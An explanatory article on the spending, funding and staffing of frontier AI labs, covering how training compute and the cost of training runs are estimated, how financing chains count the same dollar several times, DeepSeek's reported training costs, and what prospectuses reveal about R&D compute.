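# Costs, funding and staffing of frontier AI labs as evidence of what is at stake

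## What is counted, and how spending could show the stakes

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of a company, that trains AI models at or near the best current capability. Training a model means running enormous numbers of calculations that adjust its internal settings until its answers improve. Labs spend most of their money on compute, the computing capacity for this work. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expects to pay out $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it takes in, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which relies on people familiar with the company's finances.

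Analysts cite sums like these as evidence of how high the stakes in AI are, meaning the size of the gains and losses that depend on how AI development goes. Judging that inference requires knowing what the sums count and whose money they are, which is not obvious from a headline.

### The labs and who pays for them

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies funded by customers, shareholders and, increasingly, lenders. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reported in early December that it had yet to close its latest funding round. Neither lab owns much hardware. They rent it from cloud providers, which own data centers and lease out the machines inside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle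 and CoreWeave as providers.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of companies that own huge numbers of chips and earn most of their money from advertising, so outsiders have no separate accounts to read for either lab. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports its central research on frontier models under "Alphabet-level activities", outside the results of its individual businesses. The parent companies also no longer pay for their spending out of profits alone. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations, and it sold both stock and debt (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

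Elon Musk's lab xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. It is an unusual case because SpaceX also rents computing capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists those leases as a source of SpaceX's AI revenue, along with the chatbot Grok and the newly acquired coding tool Cursor. Even with this rental income, the AI segment spent more than twice its revenue on lasting assets in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

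The six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. They sell apps to consumers, access to models, and custom systems to businesses and governments. They also collect license fees, and some profit indirectly because AI draws customers to their cloud and advertising businesses. This indirect income makes it hard to separate a large Chinese internet company's AI business from the rest of the company, much as with Google.

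### Units of computing

Compute comes in four units: arithmetic operations, chips, electric power and dollars. They do not convert cleanly into each other.

The smallest unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. To estimate it, multiply four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilization

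Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization. It would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

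People who quote "the cost of training" often mean only the final training run, which is the run, or the few runs, that produce the model customers get. R&D compute also includes every experiment, the generation of synthetic training data, and the models that the lab never released. Inference is the running of a finished model, chiefly to answer users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and that in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final runs. If the 2024 pattern held in 2025, the final runs took well under half of OpenAI's compute, and anyone who judges the company's effort by those runs alone misses most of it.

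Chip counts can also mislead, because a new chip can do the work of several old ones, so analysts convert everything into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. Electric power is easier to observe from outside, and OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity in those terms over several years. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI converts power to chips by assuming that the power OpenAI added in a year went to roughly the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year, then dividing by what each type draws once installed. The result depends on the assumed mix. OpenAI's power roughly tripled in 2025 while its estimated computing capacity more than quadrupled, because the newer chips in that mix do more per watt.

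### Units of money

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as chips and data centers. When a lab rents its chips from a cloud provider, the provider usually records the capital expenditure, and the lab records rent. So two labs with equivalent computers can report very different capital expenditure.

Amortized cost is the part of a long-lived asset's price that an accountant or analyst charges to the period or training run that used it. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and lasts four years, and a training run uses it for three months. The run used one-sixteenth of the chip's life, so the amortized cost is $2,500. Charging the full purchase price to the run gives a figure sixteen times as high, and both figures can appear in print as "what the model cost".

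Cash burn is the cash a company spends beyond the cash it receives over a period. It can differ from a loss, sometimes by a lot. Most of Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter of 2026 came from an accounting charge, recorded because its convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) had risen in value (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Such a charge increases the loss but not the cash burn.

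A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing in future years, and it becomes an expense only as the lab receives the service. Many of the best numbers on commitments come from a prospectus, the document that a company must file (in the United States, on Form S-1) before it sells shares to the public. A company is legally liable for false statements in its prospectus, so a prospectus is a better source than a leak or an interview. But it is also written to sell shares, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy.

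Safety spending is money, computing and staff time meant to prevent harm from AI. No accounting standard defines it, so each lab can decide what to count. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a lab could assign that work to either its safety budget or its product budget.

### One dollar, counted several times

In a simplified, hypothetical example, an investor pays a lab one dollar for new shares, and the lab signs a contract to rent a dollar's worth of computing. Once the contract is signed, the cloud provider spends 60 cents on complete servers from a single chip maker and keeps 40 cents for buildings, electricity, staff and profit. The lab then uses the servers and pays its bill. The 60 cents is based on Epoch AI's estimate that servers make up about 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large AI data center.

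| Event | What the headline reports | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investor buys shares | Funding for the lab | $1.00 |
| Lab signs the contract | Compute commitment | $1.00 |
| Provider buys servers | Capital expenditure | $0.60 |
| Chip maker delivers them | Chip maker's revenue | $0.60 |
| Lab pays for the computing | Lab's compute expense | $1.00 |
| Provider receives the payment | Provider's revenue | $1.00 |

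Every line is accurate and the column adds up to $5.20, but only one dollar came in. Economists avoid this problem by counting at each step only what a company adds beyond what it bought from others. That is 40 cents for the provider and 60 cents for the chip maker, which adds up to one dollar. The events can also fall years apart, so that the same dollar counts toward the totals for 2026 as a commitment and those for 2029 as an expense.

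The total grows further if the provider also invests in the lab. Suppose it puts 20 of its 40 cents into new shares of the lab. The lab announces another funding round and rents another 20 cents of computing, the provider reinvests 4 cents of that, and so on. In the end the lab has raised 1 + 0.20 + 0.04 + … = $1.25 and the amounts in the headlines add up to $6.50, but the outside investor has still put in only one dollar.

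Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, have made significant investments in it, compete with it and buy its products, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). These investors give up real money and take a real risk. But a funding round led by a lab's own suppliers is weaker evidence of outside confidence than the same sum from a pension fund, because the suppliers can expect some of the money back as sales.

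Investors sometimes finance a lab's computing without putting money into the lab. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement for Anthropic. Banks and investment funds lend to a company that exists only for this deal. That company buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have the racks as collateral, and the chip company Broadcom, which profits from the deployment, covers part of any remaining loss. The same racks can therefore be counted as a loan, a sale and Anthropic's lease commitment, and part of their value can be counted again as Broadcom's guarantee.

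The overlap is hard to remove using public documents. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors points out that the companies selling compute to Anthropic also report that compute in their own filings, and that those filings include the two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, only within larger totals. The opposite mistake is to credit the labs with everything the industry builds. Worldwide capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, but Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs.

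It is practical to count spending at a single point in the chain of payments, chosen to suit the question. A lab's own compute expense is the best measure of that lab's effort. Capital expenditure is a better measure of what the whole industry is building, and money from outside the circle of companies that fund and buy from one another is the best measure of the size of investors' bets.

### What the spending might indicate

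Even if the count is right, a reader might infer at least three different things from a large sum: that the spender expects a large reward, that it fears losing to a rival, or that it sees great danger in the technology. That danger includes loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against people's intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse.

Spending could reflect expected reward, rivalry or perceived danger, and each needs its own argument to connect it to the stakes. Spending shows only that the payer hopes to get back more than it spent, and the payer's profit can differ from the benefit or harm to everyone else. Two labs competing for the same customers can push up each other's budgets even if the potential reward stays the same. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company, so a lab's budget for building models need not rise or fall with the danger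 its managers see.

Anthropic's prospectus has material for all three. TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) quotes a letter in which the founders call AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history". The company describes the market for compute as intensely competitive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the building of better AI. Mowshowitz also complains that the document mentions existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) only briefly and plays the danger down. This is one critic's reading, but it illustrates the difficulty. The same company, with the same compute bill, can look like a firm that expects riches, one that is trying to stay ahead of its competitors,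 or one that thinks its product may be catastrophic and builds it anyway. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its stockholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, so profit need not be the only reason for any particular expense.

All three inferences are about beliefs, which can still be false even when billions are spent on them. OpenAI knows its finances better than any outsider does, yet Dina noted that its expected cash burn for 2026 is about 80% above its own earlier forecast. It is far harder to predict what AI will be worth in 2035, or how dangerous it will be, than to predict a company's spending for one year.

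Plans call for more caution than past costs, because money already spent is at least money that somebody gave up. Anthropic's commitments, about $895 billion in Nolan's account of the amended prospectus, are about fifty times its operating expenses for the third quarter of 2026, but they are spread over many years. Some contracts can also be cancelled; one of SpaceX's large computing agreements includes a right to cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A figure in a presentation to investors binds the company even less than a contract does. OpenAI's planned computing bill up to 2030 grew by about 43% between February and July 2026, although Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the later figure may cover more categories. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash burn for the period, which is possible because its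 partners finance much of the construction.

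## Estimating the cost of one training run

Labs seldom publish the cost of a final training run, so outsiders estimate it by working out how many operations the run took and then what those operations cost.

### Counting the operations

If a lab has published the size of its model and the amount of training data, a short formula is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the internal settings that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes. The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two of these are for making a prediction, when the chips multiply each parameter by a number and add the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

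The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both figures for V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of them, 37 billion, to process each token. Only these active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would make it about 18 times too high.

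The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more arithmetic as texts get longer. Epoch AI calculates that when V3 generates text, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, this happens at around 50,000 tokens. The formula therefore works well for training on short texts but underestimates the arithmetic for long ones.

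When a lab keeps its model's size secret, analysts can fall back on the hardware formula from the previous section, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and utilization. Satellite images of a data center can help them estimate the number of chips, and announcement dates the running time. They mostly have to guess utilization unless the lab reports it.

For many closed models, neither formula has usable inputs. Epoch AI then infers compute from a model's benchmark scores or from executives' remarks, and labels the results as low-precision or speculative. For example, Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Converting that range back into dollars would therefore not give an independent estimate of the cost. The estimate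 for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is even less reliable, because it depends on a series of guesses that starts from an older model.

### Converting operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so everything before the price gives the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The chips' peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The H100 is equally fast at arithmetic but exchanges data with other chips more quickly.

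Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 35% utilization. Each chip completes about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run needs about 80 million chip-hours, or 33 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $160 million. It would cost about $120 million at $1.50 and about $240 million at $3.

The price is not the only soft number here. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for ordinary training, so the example uses the most favorable end of their range. The cost of the same 10²⁶ FLOP under different assumptions is:

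| Utilization | $1.50 per chip-hour | $2 per chip-hour | $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |
| 25% | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million |
| 15% | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |

The highest figure is almost five times the lowest, for the same number of operations. The cost also depends on the number format. Chips calculate faster when they store numbers less precisely, so Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 1.5 times as high for models trained in an 8-bit format. At 35% utilization and $2 an hour, that lowers the cost from $160 million to about $105 million.

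Two dollars is a reasonable middle value for the price of an H100-hour. Epoch AI describes it as the general industry trend. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a paper on a biology project that used AI agents, also assumes $2 and puts it close to the median on-demand price of its chips in 2026. Cost estimates are often ambiguous about whether they include idle chips. This small project's chip bill of about $4,000 covers only the hours in which chips were working. In the part of the project with complete logs, an average of three of the machine's eight chips were active, so paying for the whole machine around the clock would have made the bill about 2.7 times as high.

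An analyst who knows the chips and the running time can estimate the cost from chip-hours, without estimating FLOP first. For one large OpenAI run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a duration of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, treating each pair as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. But all three guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random combinations of the inputs and records the spread of the results. If the three inputs vary independently, about 80% of the results fall between $200 million and $750 million, which is still a wide range given that Epoch AI thought it knew the run's location and approximate dates.

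### The study that set the method

Much of this approach comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The paper selects 41 models from Epoch AI's database of notable models, all released by the end of 2023 and among the ten most compute-intensive at release. (An earlier summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, covered up to 45 models and gave a slightly different margin of error.) The paper also collects 142 historical prices for buying or renting chips, and it estimates the cost of training in three ways.

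Cottier and colleagues prefer an approach that covers hardware and energy. They multiply the price of a chip by 1.64 to include the rest of the server, and again by 1.23 to include the network that connects the servers, so an installed chip costs about twice its purchase price. The hardware cost of a run is the value that this equipment loses during training, and the cost of electricity is added to it. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips offer more speed per dollar. For the $40,000 chip in the previous section's example, a three-month run starting when the chip is new would cost about $3,200 before electricity, compared with $2,500 if the price is spread evenly over four years.

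Google's AI chips, called TPUs, are harder to price because Google does not sell them. For the fourth generation, Cottier and colleagues estimated about $2,200 per chip from manufacturing costs and about $12,100 from the price of comparable Nvidia chips. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. This uncertainty carries over to any cost estimate for a Google model of that period.

By this method, the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, 20 times the amount charged to the run. A company that wanted to train a similar model on its own hardware had to raise roughly $800 million, even if it could use the hardware for other work afterwards.

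The simpler cloud approach multiplies chip-hours by a historical rental price, normally the discounted rate for a three-year contract. Its estimates were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think they are usually too high, because most frontier developers owned their chips or had private deals with a provider.

The full-development approach adds the cost of experiments, failed attempts and staff. The team applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. When company shares given to staff were included, research and engineering staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, hardware 47–64%, and energy 2–6%. Without the shares, staff made up 19–33%.

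These percentages depend on strong assumptions. Cottier and colleagues inferred working time from the contributor lists in the models' papers, and Gemini's list has 941 names. To account for experiments, they assumed that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this on a few older projects, such as BLOOM, an openly developed language model for which smaller versions used about 63% of the compute. Company accounts have since suggested that final runs are a much smaller share of R&D compute than a factor of 2.2 would imply.

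For models trained on Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times their central cost estimate, which for GPT-4's final run means $12 million to $160 million. They could check their method against independently known costs for only two models. OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to its training log, while the cloud approach gave $1.5 million and the hardware approach $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the known figures imply about $1.2 million, and here the hardware approach came closer. Both models cost a small fraction of what GPT-4 did, so they are a limited test of the method at the frontier.

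The growth rate is more reliable than the individual costs, because an error that affects every model equally, such as estimating each cost at half its true value, doesn't change the trend. Under the hardware approach, costs have grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The cloud approach gives 2.5. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the rate to about 3. If costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027.

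### The largest known runs since GPT-4

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's database with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 followed that July. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. It started from what was known about Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up training, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours, which works out to about $2 an hour. Dividing the FLOP estimate by the chip-hours implies that the chips ran at 57% of the peak speed used in the worked example, well above the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume. At 35%, the same number of operations would have cost about $800 million. xAI may have used a faster number format for part of the work, or one of the estimates may be off. Either way, the cost of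 the largest known run is uncertain by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5 a year. The two rates are consistent, because the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, and 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4.

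The record cost of a training run has grown more slowly. Using Epoch AI's database, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record rose roughly tenfold, after adjusting for inflation, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. That is about a doubling every year. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have multiplied the record by about 65 over the same period.

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the estimated cost of a training run grew about twelvefold in 28 months, or close to threefold a year. No larger run has entered the public record since then. Missing data seems a likelier explanation for most of this gap than an actual plateau, because the database can only include models whose compute someone can estimate, and Anthropic's compute spending, for one, has kept growing about fourfold a year. That spending does not prove that larger final runs took place, since some of it went to experiments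 and to serving customers.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost of all is an official one. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* included this calculation:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning from 14.8 trillion tokens) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
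| Post-training (turning the result into an assistant) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek counted the chip-hours but assumed the price of $2 per hour. It trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the $5.576 million is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, not a bill it paid. The report states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to measure how much it contributes.) The table also has no line for salaries.

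The figure holds up well when checked, though some readers doubted it. Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the earlier formula gave for V3 by the pre-training chip-hours implies that each chip ran at about 35% of its 16-bit peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, and utilization was only about 23% when measured against the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use. Neither rate is suspicious. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used different formulas and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, reasonably close to the reported 2.8 million.

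Other developers have disclosed chip-hours for models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. The software developer Simon Willison compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists several more. At the same $2 an hour, the costs would be:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
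|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 billion | Not listed | 2.1 million | $4 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million | $6 million |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | About 6 million | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 30.8 million | $62 million |

Llama 3.1 took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. It also has 11 times as many active parameters, because it uses all its parameters on every token, so Meta's chips did almost as much useful arithmetic per hour as DeepSeek's. V3 was cheaper mainly because it performs well without using most of its parameters on each token, which is an important but not mysterious achievement. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a smaller and later model, took fewer chip-hours than V3.

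The misreading began when people compared $5.6 million with figures that measured something else. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3 at one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* describes a panic among investors, who compared the figure with remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. Asked whether GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, Altman had said it cost more. Amodei had also given $100 million as the cost of then-current models. Neither explained what the number included. It could have been the final run alone, since 30,000 chips at $3 an hour cost $108 million over 50 days, or it could have included experiments, failed runs and other expenses. GPT-4 had also finished training in August 2022, more than two years before V3 came out.

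DeepSeek is hardly to blame for this, since it printed the exclusions next to the total. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* makes the same point in a correction and criticizes the public reaction.

The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, and that running them cost a further $944 million. The $1.6 billion is nearly 300 times the V3 figure, but it covers much more than training V3. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, a related trading firm, and the two use them for trading, research, training and serving users. The estimate is therefore useful for judging what it takes to run a lab like DeepSeek, but it is very little help in working out the price of one model.

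DeepSeek later published a cost of $294,000 for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. The main run took 80 hours on 512 chips, or about 41,000 chip-hours, which would cost $82,000 at $2 an hour. The rest went to a preliminary version called R1-Zero and to creating training data. But DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3's pre-trained model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, so the $294,000 covers only the additional training. DeepSeek also acknowledged running early experiments with smaller models on older Nvidia chips, the sort of research that the V3 total left out.

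*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger successor to V3, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. That comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. If the chips worked at the same speed and price as they did for V3, pre-training would have cost about $16 million. That is little for a model that DeepSeek placed only about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

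Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) relays a report from October that DeepSeek was seeking up to 100 billion yuan, mainly for computing. DeepSeek did not comment. The sum is more than 900 times the rough estimate for pre-training V4. The new information therefore supports the original $5.6 million figure as the cost of a final run, but suggests even more strongly that competing in AI costs much more.

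### Costs that the estimates miss

Reinforcement learning is now the biggest technical problem for these estimates. The model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In V3's budget, all of post-training, including reinforcement learning, took only 0.2% of the chip-hours. Within months, other developers were spending far more on reinforcement learning. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $530,000 on that stage of its M1 model, using 512 chips for three weeks, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

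The formula based on parameters and tokens does not fit reinforcement learning. The model has to write out each attempt before it can learn from it, and the published size of a training dataset normally does not include those attempts. Writing text also uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does, but it is unclear how much less. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost $28 million at 20% utilization and $560 million at 1%. Even if a lab disclosed its exact number of operations, outsiders would still not know the cost to within a factor of ten.

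Estimates can also miss failed work. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of V3 during training. V4's training error repeatedly jumped, however, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes rolling the model back to an earlier state and using a special training mode that adds about 20% to the running time while active. DeepSeek considers the overall overhead negligible. But work discarded in a rollback uses chip-hours without adding to the reported token count, so an estimate from model size and data misses it, while an estimate from chips and running time includes it if the analyst has the right dates. Neither method counts a run that a lab abandons without releasing anything.

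A model's training cost can be hard to estimate even after its release. MiniMax did not disclose enough about its video generator Hailuo 02 for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu put its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Their central guess of $18 million would be about 40% of the company's spending on final training runs in 2025. Excluding all Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to final runs falls from about 23% to 12%. MiniMax published its total R&D compute spending when it went public, so Denain and Wu did not have to estimate that figure.

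## What company accounts reveal about spending

A prospectus like MiniMax's is the best evidence of a lab's total spending, partly because outside accountants check the annual statements in it. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 the first "largely audited" look at the finances of a leading AI company. But the widely quoted 2026 results are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

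Leaked copies of audited accounts rank next. An auditor has checked the numbers, but a leak seldom includes the notes that explain what each line covers, and nobody is accountable for what the leaker left out. Presentations to investors are weaker evidence, since the company picks its own definitions and mixes results with forecasts. A press report is at best as reliable as the document behind it, and sometimes less so, because a phrase like "spent on training" can refer to any of several lines in the accounts. Estimates by outsiders come last because they start from the other sources and add assumptions.

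Legal testimony is hard to rank among these sources. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, three times the figure for 2025. Witnesses have strong reasons not to lie, but his figure was a round number and partly a forecast.

Less reliable documents are sometimes more informative. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each company or how much it pays each one. By contrast, the most detailed public breakdown of a frontier lab's compute is based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in 2024.

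### Experiments, final runs and serving users

Documents seen by journalists put OpenAI's 2024 compute expenses at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, according to The Information and The New York Times. The research figure was amortized, so it covered only part of that year's research compute. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, which makes the full amount $2 billion. Because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch AI combined them, giving about $5 billion for R&D and about $2 billion for inference.

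The guess about amortization changes the estimate of R&D compute spending only modestly. The estimate is $6 billion if OpenAI spread the cost over three years, or $7 billion over four.

To find out how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. This window starts and ends later than the spending because a lab pays for a model some months before it comes out. GPT-4.5, the large run estimated in the previous section at $200 million to $750 million, dominates the total. Taking the middle of each of Epoch AI's assumed ranges gives about $390 million for that run. For the other models, Epoch AI used wide ranges of training compute, such as 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, and 1% to 30% of the base model's compute for OpenAI's early reasoning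 models.

The final training runs together cost roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute. Even if the GPT-4.5 run cost $750 million, it would be only 15% of R&D compute spending.

The total is the weakest part of this estimate, because OpenAI produced the figures in September 2024 and projected the last quarter. Epoch AI considers them roughly right, because OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and by most accounts lost a lot of money, which fits a compute expense of around $6 billion. The inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

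Data from one company in one year is weak evidence for a general pattern. In January 2026, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong, and their prospectuses gave figures for R&D compute. Denain and Wu used these figures to repeat the analysis.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
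| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The Chinese companies' R&D totals come from filings, but the costs of their final training runs are still estimates. Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the formula from the previous section and ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws. In each draw, they used the same price and utilization for every model. This is sensible, since if chips were cheap in 2025, they were probably cheap for all of a company's models. It also increases the uncertainty, because a wrong price pushes every estimate in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out.

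Denain and Wu state an error range for only one share, the 12.2% for MiniMax without its Hailuo video models. The 90% interval runs from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is somewhat too low, because the calculation excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the R&D total.

The article's text gives a utilization range of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1–10%. The middle of the first range is about 10% and the middle of the second about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. If reinforcement learning makes up a tenth of a model's FLOP, switching from the text's range to the appendix's raises the estimated cost of the whole run by about 44%. The appendix describes the simulation, so the published shares are probably based on its range. If the text's range is correct, those shares are too high for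 models that relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

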